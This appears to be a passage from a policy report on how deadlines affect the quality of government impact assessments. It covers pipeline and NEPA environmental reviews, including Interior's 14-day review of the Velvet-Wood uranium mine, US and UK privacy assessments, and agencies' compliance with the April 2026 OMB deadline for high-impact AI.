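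The ETC Tiger Pipeline crossed no high-risk ground and the Midcontinent Express Pipeline crossed 85 miles of it, yet their assessments also list the same promised safeguards against erosion and slope failure, in almost the same sentences. A reader would have to search several assessments to learn that this was standard wording rather than a plan for a particular hillside. A promise in the city's assessments that "staff will review all flagged claims" would have the same defect if it appeared in the assessment of every system.

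Hileman and colleagues say that recycled text isn't bad in itself and doesn't show that FERC was neglecting its job. Their claim that the wording hinders understanding is reasonable, but they didn't test it on readers. They also find it noteworthy that FERC approved all 46 pipelines, but this was inevitable because they took the sample from FERC's list of approved projects. Their better evidence is that FERC has rejected only two pipeline applications since 1999, about 0.4% of the total, and neither for environmental or social reasons. The low rejection rate may partly reflect companies dropping their worst proposals early.

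### What a test of deadlines would need

Neither study of environmental text compared documents written under different time limits. A full environmental impact statement generally takes two to five years, so the findings describe copying by people who had plenty of time. They are weak evidence about what happens in the 14-day and 28-day reviews that the US government has since introduced.

To test the effect of deadlines, researchers could compare projects on either side of a rule change, as in the study of company accounts, but they would also need to know when work on each assessment began and ended. Publication dates aren't enough, because an agency can start work long before the official start date.

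Researchers should measure bad reuse of text rather than reuse in general. They could start from the pipeline method by counting the pairs of assessments that use the same words about very different risks, then checking whether the count rises after the time limit is shortened. They should also score the content, as the Mercatus Center did, preferably with scorers who don't know how long each assessor had.

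The sets of documents would have to include the short assessments and the projects that agencies exempted from study. An agency under pressure might prepare its full statements as carefully as before but write fewer of them, and a sample of statements alone would miss the change. *NEPATEC v2.0*, by Munikoti, Nally and colleagues, describes a standardised collection of environmental review documents assembled at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. This collection could supply some of the material.

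Copying can be harder to detect in newer documents than in those the earlier studies examined, because a language model can reword a standard paragraph for each project. Measured copying could therefore fall as deadlines tightened, even if the assessments had become more alike in substance. Researchers would have to compare the specific facts in each assessment, such as the miles of unstable ground or the share of honest families flagged.

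## Environmental reviews under very short time limits

In April 2025 the US Department of the Interior, which manages much of the country's public land, told its staff to finish some environmental reviews in two to four weeks instead of one to two years. At least one of the resulting assessments is public in full, so anyone can check what it covers.

### Why reviews usually take years

Stevenson (2025), in *Interior wants to do NEPA reviews in 28 days*, cites a study of more than 41,000 US Forest Service decisions made between 2004 and 2020. The median environmental impact statement took 2.8 years, and the median environmental assessment took 1.2 years.

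These figures measure calendar time, and staff may work on a review for only a small part of it. Jamie Pleune, a law professor who worked on the study, names staff shortages as a main reason for delay. Some fieldwork also has to wait for the right season, because nobody can properly survey a site's birds or streamside plants in midwinter. Companies sometimes change their plans partway through, so staff have to redo some of the analysis.

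Other offices can also delay a review. The federal Permitting Dashboard, a public website that tracks large projects, lists a mining proposal for which officials decided in December 2020 to write an environmental assessment (EA), the short form of review. In April 2026, more than five years later, they moved the due date for the final EA from 15 April to 22 June, as part of an extension that also covered consultation about historic sites.

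Some delays are political. *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum's DOI* (Gerard, 2026) describes the Jackalope Wind farm, whose review has been stuck since March 2024. Gerard blames a July 2025 memo that sends every wind and solar decision to the Interior secretary's office, though the review had stalled more than a year earlier.

If most of the 1.2 years is spent waiting, an agency could finish much sooner without doing less analysis, but it would need enough specialists to start immediately. The FDA received money for staff along with its deadlines, whereas Interior set its new limits while losing staff. Stevenson reports that about 1,100 workers had resigned from Interior's Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which handles most of the mining applications.

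### From two years to 28 days

Congress first wrote time limits into the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in 2023. The law allows one year and 75 pages for an environmental assessment, and two years and 150 pages for an environmental impact statement, or 300 pages if the project is extraordinarily complex. Citations and appendices don't count towards the page limits.

Older White House rules had set similar lengths as the norm for an EIS, but agencies mostly exceeded them. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) found a median of 447 pages among 656 final statements, and 840 pages at the BLM. Only 7% had 150 pages or fewer. Excluding front matter and lists, which the limit didn't cover, 19% of the statements from 2018 met the limit. Appendices added a median of 423 pages, so an agency could comply with the new law by moving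 material into them.

Environmental impact statements weren't always long. Bennon and Wilson (2023) note in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* that state highway departments drafted 423 statements in the summer of 1971, most under 15 pages.

The 2023 limits were fairly weak at first. Signal Peak Energy, a coal company, sued to speed up the review of a 175-million-ton expansion of its Bull Mountains mine in Montana, but a federal court refused in 2024, according to *Federal Court Clarifies 2023 Changes to National Environmental Policy Act* by Earthjustice, a law group that represented conservationists in the case.

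The executive branch introduced much shorter limits. President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, and in April the Department of the Interior (2025) announced emergency procedures that would cut a "multi-year permitting process down to just 28 days".

| | Environmental assessment | Environmental impact statement |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Service median, 2004–2020 | 1.2 years | 2.8 years |
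| Limit in the 2023 law | 1 year | 2 years |
| Interior's emergency procedures | About 14 days | About 28 days |

The procedures cover oil, gas, coal, uranium, critical minerals and some other kinds of energy, but not wind or solar. A company has to request them and an official has to agree. In its FAQ, the Department of the Interior says staff won't ask for public comments on an EA, but will ask for them on an EIS and hold a public meeting. Stevenson puts the EIS comment period at ten days. Tribes and historic preservation offices have seven days to respond to either an EA or an EIS.

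Much therefore depends on whether officials initially decide that a project's effects are likely to be significant. If they decide otherwise, the review gets half the time and no public comments, so people outside the agency have little chance to point out an effect that would have changed the decision.

Staff can also tell the Fish and Wildlife Service about a possible threat to an endangered species and go ahead, leaving the full consultation until after the emergency ends, when a mine may already have been running for years.

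Interior has since loosened its ordinary rules too. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), finalized on 24 February, kept the provision for emergencies and moved most other procedures into a handbook, which the department can change more quickly than a regulation. The handbook includes the 2023 deadlines and page limits. Interior had first put the changes into force as an interim final rule, the same shortcut agencies used for the hurried health insurance rules. Gerard reports that under the new rules the BLM no longer asks for public comments on some draft impact statements, though doing so had been standard practice for 46 years.

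### Eleven days at Velvet-Wood

The Velvet-Wood project, in south-eastern Utah, was the first that Interior approved under the 14-day limit. The company Anfield wanted to reopen an underground uranium and vanadium mine, inactive since 1984, and tunnel to a second ore body nearby. An official approved using the emergency procedures on 12 May 2025, and the BLM signed its decision on 23 May.

The work took longer than those 11 days. BLM specialists saw the proposal on 28 April and visited the site on 1 May, so they had nearly four weeks. The assessment lists 18 preparers, who could have put in 360 working days in total if they had worked on nothing else, though most surely had other duties. The invented city could spend about 30 working days on each of its nine systems if it started in January. A 14-day limit is a poor guide to effort unless one also knows how many people worked on the review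 and when they began.

Much of the evidence was even older. The state had granted an air permit in 2023 and a water discharge permit in 2024. A contractor had surveyed wildlife in 2023, and BLM staff had recorded several springs in August 2024.

The assessment, the Bureau of Land Management's *Velvet-Wood Mine Plan of Operations Modification* (2025), has 67 pages and a 14-page appendix. It examines four subjects in detail: air quality, water, endangered fish in the Colorado River, and the benefit of supplying uranium and vanadium. The appendix briefly covers 22 more, including radiation and cultural sites.

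BLM staff had no calculation of the exhaust and dust from vehicles at Velvet-Wood, so they took the figures from their 2017 assessment of Daneros, another uranium mine in the same county, and multiplied them by 3.6 because Velvet-Wood could produce about that many times as much rock. The resulting figures account for 164 of the estimated 167 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

Daneros is a sensible comparison, but scaling by tonnage alone leaves out how far the trucks drive. Ore from Velvet-Wood would travel 178 miles to the company's first choice of mill or 61 miles to its second, White Mesa. Staff estimated milling pollution only for White Mesa. They may have picked the likelier mill. *Interior Rushes Approval of Velvet-Wood Uranium Mine in Utah*, from the Grand Canyon Trust, which opposes the mine, describes White Mesa as the only mill currently able to take the ore.

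The totals are also inconsistent. One page lists 167 tons of nitrogen oxides a year for the whole project, and the next lists 175 tons a year for the underground part alone.

The old tunnels at Velvet-Wood have filled with groundwater, which the company would have to pump out for as long as it mined. Nobody had done the well tests that engineers usually use to predict how far pumping will lower the water table, and staff wrote that the effect "cannot be estimated at this time". They still concluded that nearby springs would be unaffected, because a layer of mudstone separates the springs' aquifer from the one that would be pumped. That may well be right, but nobody had tested this reading of the geology by pumping.

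The estimate of how much water the mine would take from the Colorado River system leaves out the second ore body. This omission probably did not affect the fee for new water use, which helps pay for the recovery of the fish and applies only above 100 acre-feet a year. The company expects to pump about 25 gallons a minute from each part of the mine, which would total about 80 acre-feet a year if it used up all the water.

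The assessment also contains editing errors. One sentence names Energy Fuels as the company controlling the dust, though the applicant is Anfield. Energy Fuels ran the Daneros mine, so someone probably pasted the sentence from an assessment of one of its mines. A page at the end still has template placeholders for the title and date. The section on fish cites a 2007 paper on pollution in shrinking rivers, but the reference list doesn't include it. The only listed paper with a lead author of the same name is from 2008 and is about fish in the south-eastern United States.

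The slips are fairly good evidence of hurried editing but weaker evidence of hurried analysis, because the office might have borrowed the same Daneros figures even with a year to work. More time would have helped most with the groundwater analysis, but only if the BLM had used it to ask for a pumping test.

### Who could comment

The BLM didn't ask the public for comments on Velvet-Wood, though the same office had asked for comments on Daneros (Bureau of Land Management, *BLM Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Uranium Mine Plan Modification*). Two environmental groups wrote in anyway on 22 May, the day before the decision. The department said it considered their comments, but it can't have had long to act on them.

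The BLM notified 32 tribal nations by letter on 13 May. It received three written replies and met representatives of five tribes. They raised concerns about water, the trucking of uranium ore and the emergency process itself. The Fish and Wildlife Service replied on the day it heard from the BLM, agreeing that the safeguards for endangered species were appropriate.

A seven-day comment period is probably long enough for an organisation that already knows the site and has someone free to write a letter. A tenants' group in the city with one paid worker might not hear about the benefits software until the week was over. Comments can also catch errors as well as raise objections. Someone from outside the office might have noticed that the figure for underground emissions was larger than the total.

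### Challenges in court

Nobody appears to have sued over Velvet-Wood by late 2026. Because an acting assistant secretary had signed the decision, opponents could not appeal it within the department and would have had to go to federal court.

The Bull Mountains coal mine ended up in court again after Interior's mining office approved its expansion on 6 June 2025. Earthjustice's *Interior Approves Expansion for Lawless Montana Coal Mine Without Public Review* reports that the office used the emergency procedures. The complaint, filed on 3 March and published by Earthjustice (2026), accuses the office of skipping the draft impact statement and ignoring related public comments. This is the opponents' account. The review was also under way well before the emergency, since the company had sued in 2024 to speed it up, so the 28-day limit can't explain everything in it.

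Other suits challenge the rules themselves. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program reports in *Interior Released Emergency Permitting Procedures for Fossil Fuel and Critical Minerals Projects* that a group of states sued over the energy emergency order on 9 May 2025. In the Center for Biological Diversity's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), environmental groups argue that Interior's new NEPA rule unlawfully removes the public from reviews. Gerard expects them to struggle, because the Supreme Court has told judges to defer to agencies on how to carry out reviews.

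It is hard to predict how often opponents will sue over very fast reviews. Opponents sued over 28% of the 355 large projects that Bennon and Wilson studied, but the rate varied widely by type. It was nearly two-thirds for solar projects, 50% for pipelines, 38% for wind projects and 31% for power lines. Two of these four types can't use the emergency procedures.

Energy projects with more private money had shorter reviews and more lawsuits than publicly funded transport projects. Ruple and Race found a similar pattern among agencies. In both cases, the projects with faster reviews may simply have been more contested.

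Kathleen Sgamma, then the outgoing president of an oil and gas trade group, told Stevenson that it is difficult to produce a legally defensible review under these limits with Interior's current staff. Ann Maest, a geochemist who often reviews NEPA documents for environmental groups, warned that a thin review can also hurt the company, which may later be blamed for metals that were already in the water but that nobody recorded.

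### Copied reports and AI

The wrong company name in the Velvet-Wood assessment is a mild example of a known problem. In 2020 a draft environmental report on dredging in Shenzhen Bay, in southern China, repeatedly named Zhanjiang, a different port city. Someone had evidently reused text without reading it closely. Haste is only one possible cause, and the mistake doesn't show how much time the writers had.

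Errors of this kind matter more when they affect the reason for a decision. Inside Climate News' *Error in a Recent BLM Lease Sale Has Wyoming Residents Concerned* describes an oil and gas lease sale covering 284 parcels in Wyoming. The BLM rated every parcel as highly suitable for leasing, but appears to have used the wrong table to support the rating. It isn't clear that a short deadline caused this error either.

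Agencies may soon use AI to write more of their environmental reviews. *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, by Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm that advises businesses on environmental rules, describes an Interior Department order that envisions wider use of AI in the department's decisions, with a "human in the loop". The firm warns that the material behind a decision may contain errors and that opponents may use the agency's reliance on AI against a project.

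There doesn't yet seem to be a documented case of AI putting a false statement into a US environmental review. The closest example is a government health report from May 2025, *Make America Healthy Again*. *MAHA report AI fake citations* (Tuquero, 2025) found that several of the report's citations were to papers that don't exist, which experts regard as a hallmark of AI-generated text. The health department then replaced them with real papers that supported its findings, and reworded some of the findings. The findings stayed mostly the same, so the original citations probably played little part in reaching them.

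Journalists found those errors by looking up the references in a report that had attracted national attention. Few people would check the references in a 67-page assessment of a mine, especially with no comment period, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. A bad reference also doesn't prove that AI was involved. The mismatched fish paper in the Velvet-Wood assessment could easily be a person's mistake.

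A human reviewer is a safeguard only if they have time to check the assessment. If a model drafts an assessment in an hour and the office gives a specialist one afternoon to approve it, the specialist will probably catch a wrong company name but not a wrong groundwater figure.

### The case for very short reviews

Interior's main argument is that delay is dangerous. In its decision on Velvet-Wood, it notes that American nuclear plants imported 99% of their uranium concentrate in 2023, partly from Russia. In the Bureau of Land Management's *Interior Department approves Utah uranium-vanadium mine to strengthen US mineral security*, the Interior secretary, Doug Burgum, calls the approval "a turning point". Accepting a worse review in exchange for speed would be reasonable if the mine were urgent enough. But the White House had declared the emergency four months before the approval, and the plan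 allowed for about six months of pumping before miners could fully use the old tunnels, so a few more weeks for a pumping test would have added little.

Defenders also argue that many projects do little harm. Of the 28 acres that Velvet-Wood would disturb on the surface, 25 had been disturbed before. The Bureau of Land Management's *BLM Approves Dewey‑Burdock Uranium Project* makes a similar point about a site in South Dakota, where work would disturb about 4.2 acres of public land. But acreage is a better guide to the harm from a road than from an underground mine. The tribes that wrote about Velvet-Wood were worried mainly about water and trucks, and neither depends much on how many acres the company clears.

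The quality of a review also depends on how much of the project it covers. The Bureau of Land Management's (2026) draft assessment of Dewey-Burdock leaves out drilling for uranium production, because the company wouldn't do any on public land in the first phase. The bureau's staff also wrote that they had prioritised the content to fit the law's page limits and timeline. An assessment of roads, power lines and monitoring wells can be short and accurate but omit the part of the project that worries people.

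The strongest defence of very short time limits is that staff can reuse good earlier work. Even Maest, a critic, told Stevenson that an agency might manage a faster review of a site that has already been studied, but would be "shooting in the dark" at a new one. Velvet-Wood fits this fairly well. It had old permits, recent surveys and decades of mining records, and its assessment was weakest on groundwater, where earlier work was missing.

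Reusing an earlier study works only if it covered the issues that matter for the new project. In September 2026 an Interior appeals board suspended the BLM's approval of a data centre in Nevada, which would have been the first on federal land. The BLM had relied on a review of a solar power plant. According to Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*, the board thought environmental groups were likely to show that this broke the law. The land may have been the same, but a data centre can differ greatly from a solar plant in noise and in water and electricity use. The city's manager would run the same risk by reusing last year's assessment of a payment system to cover software that ranks families by suspicion of fraud.

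## Privacy assessments: official audits and case histories

Privacy assessments resemble the work of the city's manager more closely than mine reviews do, because they also deal with software that handles information about people. US federal agencies have had to write them since 2003, long enough for auditors to check whether the assessments were on time and had much substance. Some agencies wrote very thin ones, and others ran systems for months or years without any.

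### What the law requires, and when

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to write privacy impact assessments (PIAs). *Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E-Government Act of 2002* (2003), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains what they must contain. Staff must describe what information a system will collect, why, how they will use and protect it, who else will receive it, and whether people can refuse to give it. They must also list the choices the agency made because of the assessment. For a major system, they must compare alternatives and justify the final design, but for a simple database with limited access, they may use a checklist or template.

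The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires companies and governments to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) only when their use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. IDPC's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*, from Malta's data protection regulator, counts automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal effects as high-risk. Software that ranks families for fraud investigations would therefore probably need a DPIA in Europe.

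| | US PIA | European DPIA |
|---|---|---|
| When it is due | Before the agency develops or buys the system | Before the organisation starts using the data |
| Main contents | What the agency collects, why, who receives it, how people can refuse, how the agency protects it | A description of the planned use, whether it is necessary and proportionate, the risks, the measures against them |
| Who checks it | An official who is neither buying the system nor writing the PIA | The organisation itself, and the regulator if a high risk remains |
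| Fine for not doing it | No | Yes |

The American rule is stricter about timing. If it applied to cities, the manager would have to finish the assessment before the city bought the software, when the director could still easily drop the plan. Under the European rule, the city could sign the contract in January and the manager could finish the assessment on 31 March, the day before the launch. By then, the city would probably have paid for the software and trained its staff. Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (Article 35 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, advises doing the assessment while the project is still being planned.

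### A deadline one week after the instructions

The American requirement took effect on 17 April 2003, but OMB didn't issue its guidance until 26 September. Agencies that wanted money for computer systems in the 2005 budget had to submit their PIAs by 3 October, a week later. OMB had announced that date earlier, so agencies had more than a week to prepare, but they probably wrote much of the text before they saw the final instructions.

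Route Fifty's *OMB* (2004) reports that OMB received more than 300 assessments and that Eva Kleederman, an OMB policy analyst, called their quality good. This favourable verdict deserves weight because the case resembles a compliance date for AI systems, with many assessments due on one day and late guidance. But Kleederman was also the contact person for the guidance, and OMB was judging work done to a timetable it had set.

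The figures agencies reported to OMB for fiscal year 2006 were less encouraging. Bamberger and Mulligan (2008), in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, note that 16% of the systems that needed a PIA had no complete or current one. The State Department reported PIAs for 151% of its systems, apparently because it counted systems differently, so the 16% is a rough figure at best.

### Two programmes with radio chips

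Bamberger and Mulligan compared two departments that planned, under the same law, to put similar radio chips in travel documents. A machine can read these chips without touching them.

The State Department wanted to put chips in US passports to hold the printed personal details and a digital photograph. Its privacy impact assessment (PIA) was less than two pages long and didn't mention the chips or their risks. The main risk was "skimming", where a stranger with a reader copies the data without the owner knowing. A skimmer could track American travellers or pick them out for attack. Officials had discussed skimming among themselves by January 2003 but didn't order tests until February 2005, several months after they finished the PIA.

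That same month the department proposed a rule that rejected encryption, because the chip would hold only what anyone could read on the passport's data page. After heavy criticism, it added shielding to the cover, a code to lock the chip, and encryption. The launch came a year later than planned. Bamberger and Mulligan add that the department never asked whether a radio chip was the right choice.

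The Department of Homeland Security planned to put chips in the paper forms that foreign visitors carry, to record when they left the country by land. Each chip would hold only a number that matched a record in the department's database. The department wrote two privacy impact assessments (PIAs) for the programme, US-VISIT, of eight and 33 pages, although guidance from the Office of Management and Budget didn't require a PIA for a system that covered only foreign visitors. The PIAs described how the data would move and listed the threats and countermeasures in charts. The department's chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, met privacy and immigration groups, whose concerns influenced later assessments and the design.

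In 2007 the department abandoned the chips because they couldn't serve their main purpose of showing which visitors had left. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the scrutiny prompted by the PIAs made this decision much easier. The system had also proved unreliable in tests at border crossings, so the department might have dropped it anyway.

They attribute the difference between the departments largely to who was responsible for privacy. Kelly reported directly to the head of the department, stopped the White House from editing PIAs, and claimed a right to report to Congress. Kelly also hired lawyers and technologists with privacy experience and placed privacy officers inside programmes, including US-VISIT. At the State Department, privacy was one of many duties of an assistant secretary, and that post was vacant for more than a year from May 2005.

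Finally, they credit an outside committee of privacy and security experts, which Kelly persuaded the department to create. Psychologists have found that people think harder about objections when they must explain themselves to others whose views they don't know. But the department wrote both PIAs in 2004 and named the committee's first members in February 2005, so the committee can't explain their quality. It may have helped with later decisions about the chips.

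The State Department's passport privacy impact assessment (PIA) was two pages long, although the proposal came out of a two-year process, so a short deadline doesn't explain its length. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2008), a digital rights group, told a Senate committee that most State Department PIAs ran to one or two pages, compared with 25 to 35 at Homeland Security. Another six months would probably have made little difference to the passport assessment.

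This comparison covers only two cases, and the departments differed in other ways. Homeland Security was brand new, so Kelly could shape its routines as people settled into them, which would be harder in an old department. Kelly's influence also didn't last or reach every system. Homeland Security reported for fiscal year 2006 that 76% of its systems requiring a PIA lacked a complete or current one. Kelly had resigned by then, and the post had stayed empty for ten months.

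### Systems running without an assessment

Later audits confirm that a senior privacy officer isn't enough. Biometric Update's *Is data privacy a priority for DHS* reports that Homeland Security's inspector general found in November 2020 that the privacy office had no controls to ensure staff completed the required documents.

For its *Audit of the Department of Justice's Information System Inventory Management* (2026), the DOJ Office of the Inspector General checked the privacy documents of 31 systems already in use in three parts of the department. Seventeen lacked a required document. Eight had no privacy impact assessment (PIA), and nine had no final version of the shorter assessment that determines whether a system needs one. In one case staff had the document but had forgotten to upload it. The auditors chose the systems by judgement, not at random, so the result can't be generalized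 to the department's 980 unclassified systems.

Ten of the 17 assessments had reached the department's privacy office, where some had been under review for months or years. Privacy officials blamed the delays on drafts that needed repeated revision and on staff shortages and turnover in the offices that had to answer their questions. They also thought many of the people writing the drafts didn't understand the requirements.

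The reviewers had no effective time limit, and the systems went live before they finished, so an unfinished review had the same effect as approval by default. A careful review may produce a better document, but it can't prevent harm that happens before it is finished. A quicker, rougher review before launch might have protected people more.

The Justice Department also had systems that its central technology office didn't know about. In February 2023, hackers stole more than 140 gigabytes of data from a US Marshals Service database. The database's managers had let it bypass the department's technology rules for over a decade. When the department then told every office to check its records, ten found unlisted systems. If the city's benefits department bought software without telling the privacy officer, allowing more time for reviews would make no difference.

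### Assessments that start late

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed the privacy officials of 24 major agencies. Its September 2022 report, *Federal Agency Privacy Programs*, gives government-wide figures.

| What the agencies reported | Agencies, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Too few resources for privacy work | 21 |
| Do not always start PIAs early enough to affect the design | 18 |
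| Trouble hiring people for key privacy posts | 17 |
| Do not always know which systems need a PIA | 13 |
| Cannot always hold staff accountable for completing PIAs | 13 |

One agency admitted that staff often wrote the PIA when the system was mostly or wholly complete. Privacy experts told GAO that such assessments tend to describe a programme "as is" rather than lead to changes in it. Several said that forcing earlier discussions would be their top priority for improving PIAs.

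An official at one agency said staff there normally start a PIA at least 90 days before a system gets permission to operate, but that sometimes a system has to go live sooner. GAO didn't compare the hurried PIAs with the others.

Still, 22 of the 24 agencies called PIAs generally beneficial for managing privacy risks, and 20 called them generally beneficial for influencing system design. These were privacy officials rating their own work. Most of the 20 must also have been among the 18 agencies that sometimes start PIAs too late, which is consistent if PIAs influence some systems and come too late for others.

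### Assessments that say too little

GAO has also criticised the contents of finished PIAs, particularly for surveillance technology. Biometric Update's *US oversight body demands biometrics, privacy, training upgrades at DHS, FBI* reports that in September 2023 GAO found Homeland Security had fully met only five of 12 privacy requirements for HART, a new database of biometric data such as fingerprints and faces. The PIA left out some groups of people whose data HART would hold and some organisations that would receive it. One of the basic questions in OMB's 2003 guidance is who receives the information.

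Biometric Update's *DHS needs to better assess bias, privacy impact of AI surveillance* reports a December 2024 finding that privacy impact assessments often lack operational detail and aren't tailored to each technology. FEDweek reports that, in a separate review of facial recognition, GAO found that four law enforcement agencies, including the Secret Service and the Drug Enforcement Administration, hadn't fully addressed any of the privacy requirements it checked.

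Such assessments share the weakness of the standard wording in the gas pipeline assessments. A general paragraph on cameras, for example, wouldn't tell drivers how long the police keep number plate records, or whether they combine them with other data to work out where drivers go. A hurried writer might leave out these details, but so might one with plenty of time who didn't know how officers used the cameras.

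### Contact tracing in England

England's Test and Trace programme started on 28 May 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19. It asked infected people for personal details about themselves and their contacts. The GDPR still applied in Britain, so the health department needed a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before the programme began.

The UK government launched its Test and Trace programme in 2020 without a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital privacy, threatened to take the government to court unless it carried one out immediately. The Canary's *UK government admits Test and Trace programme breaks data protection law* (2020) reported the government's admission on 20 July, more than seven weeks after the launch. According to Open Rights Group's *Government admits Test and Trace unlawful*, there was still no DPIA, and the programme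 had been unlawful since it began. The government replied that there was no evidence of anyone using the data unlawfully.

The department had not done a DPIA at all. Staff may have discussed some risks informally, but they had no document setting out which personal details the programme needed, what could go wrong with them, and what the department would do about it. A DPIA should have led them to ask, for example, which call handlers could see a contact's phone number and how soon the programme would delete it. Without those answers, it isn't clear that anyone was in a good position to notice misuse, so the lack of evidence of it isn't very reassuring.

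Computing's *Government's test-and-trace programme is illegal under GDPR* attributes the omission to the "rush" to get the system running. This is the news site's explanation, not the government's, but it is plausible for the launch. Delaying the launch would have let infections spread, so the government could easily have defended starting with a rough assessment and completing it in June. Haste is a weaker explanation for the seven weeks after the launch, though staff were no doubt still overworked.

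Campaigners, not the regulator, first revealed the omission, according to The Independent. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), did get involved early in a related project, the NHS Covid app, which alerted people who had been near an infected user. Hulme (2023), who led the ICO's operational response to Covid-19, describes its work on the app with the health department and the Welsh Government in *Protecting privacy during a pandemic*. Hulme calls early advice of this kind less glamorous than fines but "very effective".

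The app suggests that the same department could pay early attention to privacy even during a pandemic. The comparison with Test and Trace is imperfect, because Hulme was judging the ICO's own work and early advice isn't a finished assessment. The app also reached the whole country about four months after Test and Trace, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its developers' extra time from the effect of the advice.

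### Haste, or something else?

A late, thin or missing assessment can result from haste, but also from too few staff, weak penalties, or a lack of critical readers or knowledge. None of these audits or case histories compares similar assessments written with more and less time, so they are much weaker evidence about deadlines than the studies of patents and drug approvals. In some of the cases, though, a shortage of time can't have been the main problem.

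Staff shortages are the hardest cause to separate from haste, because both reduce the hours available for each assessment. The city could double those hours by hiring two more people or by starting twice as early. But the Justice Department's backlog suggests that extra time doesn't help much when too few people are available to answer reviewers' questions. Homeland Security's privacy office told GAO that 35% of its posts were vacant, largely because it lacked qualified applicants. More money can't quickly fix that kind of shortage.

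Penalties probably matter too. An American manager who launches a system late will be criticized by the boss, while one who launches without a PIA risks very little. Experts told GAO that the law seems to lack real enforcement, and that some systems with significant effects on privacy had run for years with no PIA or an inaccurate one. This fits Carpenter and colleagues' argument that officials fear missing a deadline more than making a poor decision. The GDPR allows fines, but the British health department still went ahead without a DPIA. A lawsuit may have worried it more than a fine, which would mostly have moved public money from one part of government to another.

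It also helps if someone outside the agency reads the assessment while it can still change the decision. Bamberger and Mulligan point to environmental reviews, which the PIA requirement roughly copied. Many agencies resisted those reviews in the early 1970s, and took them more seriously after courts began to halt projects and the White House issued detailed rules. PIAs have had fewer critical readers. The law provides no public comment period, and nobody had challenged a PIA in court by 2008. In 2006 a judge allowed an agency to keep its PIA drafts secret. The Center for Democracy & Technology wrote to the secretary of state in 2007 to complain about the passport PIA and got no reply.

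Sometimes the people writing the assessment don't know what to ask. Of the 24 agencies in GAO's survey, 20 said they struggled to apply privacy requirements to new technologies, and 13 of those blamed a lack of guidance or expertise on subjects such as cloud services and AI. GAO recommended that OMB help agencies share good examples of PIAs. OMB had documented no action by March 2024, according to GAO's *Privacy* (2022), a page that tracks its recommendations.

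The problem is probably worse for AI. Biometric Update's *Key privacy gaps in Washington's AI policy not addressed, audit finds* reports that GAO warned in April 2026 that, without clearer direction, agencies writing PIAs may not recognise the privacy harms AI can introduce. AI differs from ordinary software partly because the data behind it can change unexpectedly over time, in ways that are hard to detect. A city official using a template designed for ordinary databases might never think to ask whether the benefits software would still work if different people began claiming housing benefit. Having more time to fill in the same template wouldn't necessarily lead the official to ask.

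## The April 2026 deadline for US federal agencies

US federal agencies also have to write assessments designed specifically for AI. By 3 April 2026 they had to finish them for the riskiest systems they were using, or switch those systems off. This strict default for missing the deadline is much like the "hammers" that Lipton recommends.

### What the memo requires

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the rule in its 2025 memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The rule applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, their safety, or their access to housing, credit or government services. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, job screening and the detection of fraud in government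 services. Officials can overrule the presumption, but they must give the agency's chief AI officer a written explanation and publish a summary.

For each high-impact use, the agency must test the AI beforehand, complete an impact assessment, monitor the AI for problems, train the staff who operate it, and make sure people can step in. It must also offer the people affected a human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and let users and the public send feedback.

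The impact assessment must compare the AI's expected benefit with the existing process, describe the data, list possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and explain how the agency will reduce them. It must also cover costs and include a schedule for repeating the assessment. A reviewer from the same agency who didn't help develop the system must comment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign. The memo doesn't require a comparison with other possible solutions, so the city's manager could compare the software only with the current way of catching fraud.

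Agencies had 365 days to document all this, and had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply. Small, short pilots are exempt. A chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risks or seriously obstruct critical operations. That officer also has to promote AI within the agency, so they have a stake in the result, like the city's manager.

### One year or two

In practice agencies had longer than 365 days, because the Biden administration had issued a similar memo, M-24-10, in March 2024. That memo told agencies to stop using non-compliant systems from December 2024, according to Just Security. The government technology news site FedScoop reported that OMB gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) short extensions for five uses. Langevin (2026) compares the two memos in *Who Governs Government AI?*. Both require testing, an impact assessment and an independent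 review, but the newer one drops the duties to notify the public and let people opt out, and adds the cost analysis and the signature.

Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), called the two years agencies had to comply "a pretty decent runway". But agencies lost some of that time because the government shut down for 43 days in late 2025, and DHS had been in a partial shutdown for several weeks when the deadline passed.

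The same deadline also put much more pressure on some agencies than on others. The Department of Labor had one high-impact use, while the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had 90 in operation. A single team taking VA's uses one at a time over a year would have had less than three working days for each, though VA surely had more than one team.

### What agencies did by the deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on 28 agencies that its journalists contacted. The responses fall into six groups, with some agencies in more than one.

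| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Completed | Labor, for a tool that removes personal details from documents; VA, which filled in the compliance fields for 90 uses |
| Reclassified as not high-impact | Energy, for two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory; the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for a records management system |
| Withdrawn | VA, which moved four uses from "deployed" to "pre-deployment" or "retired"; State, which retired a pilot |
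| Waived | Energy, for the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory |
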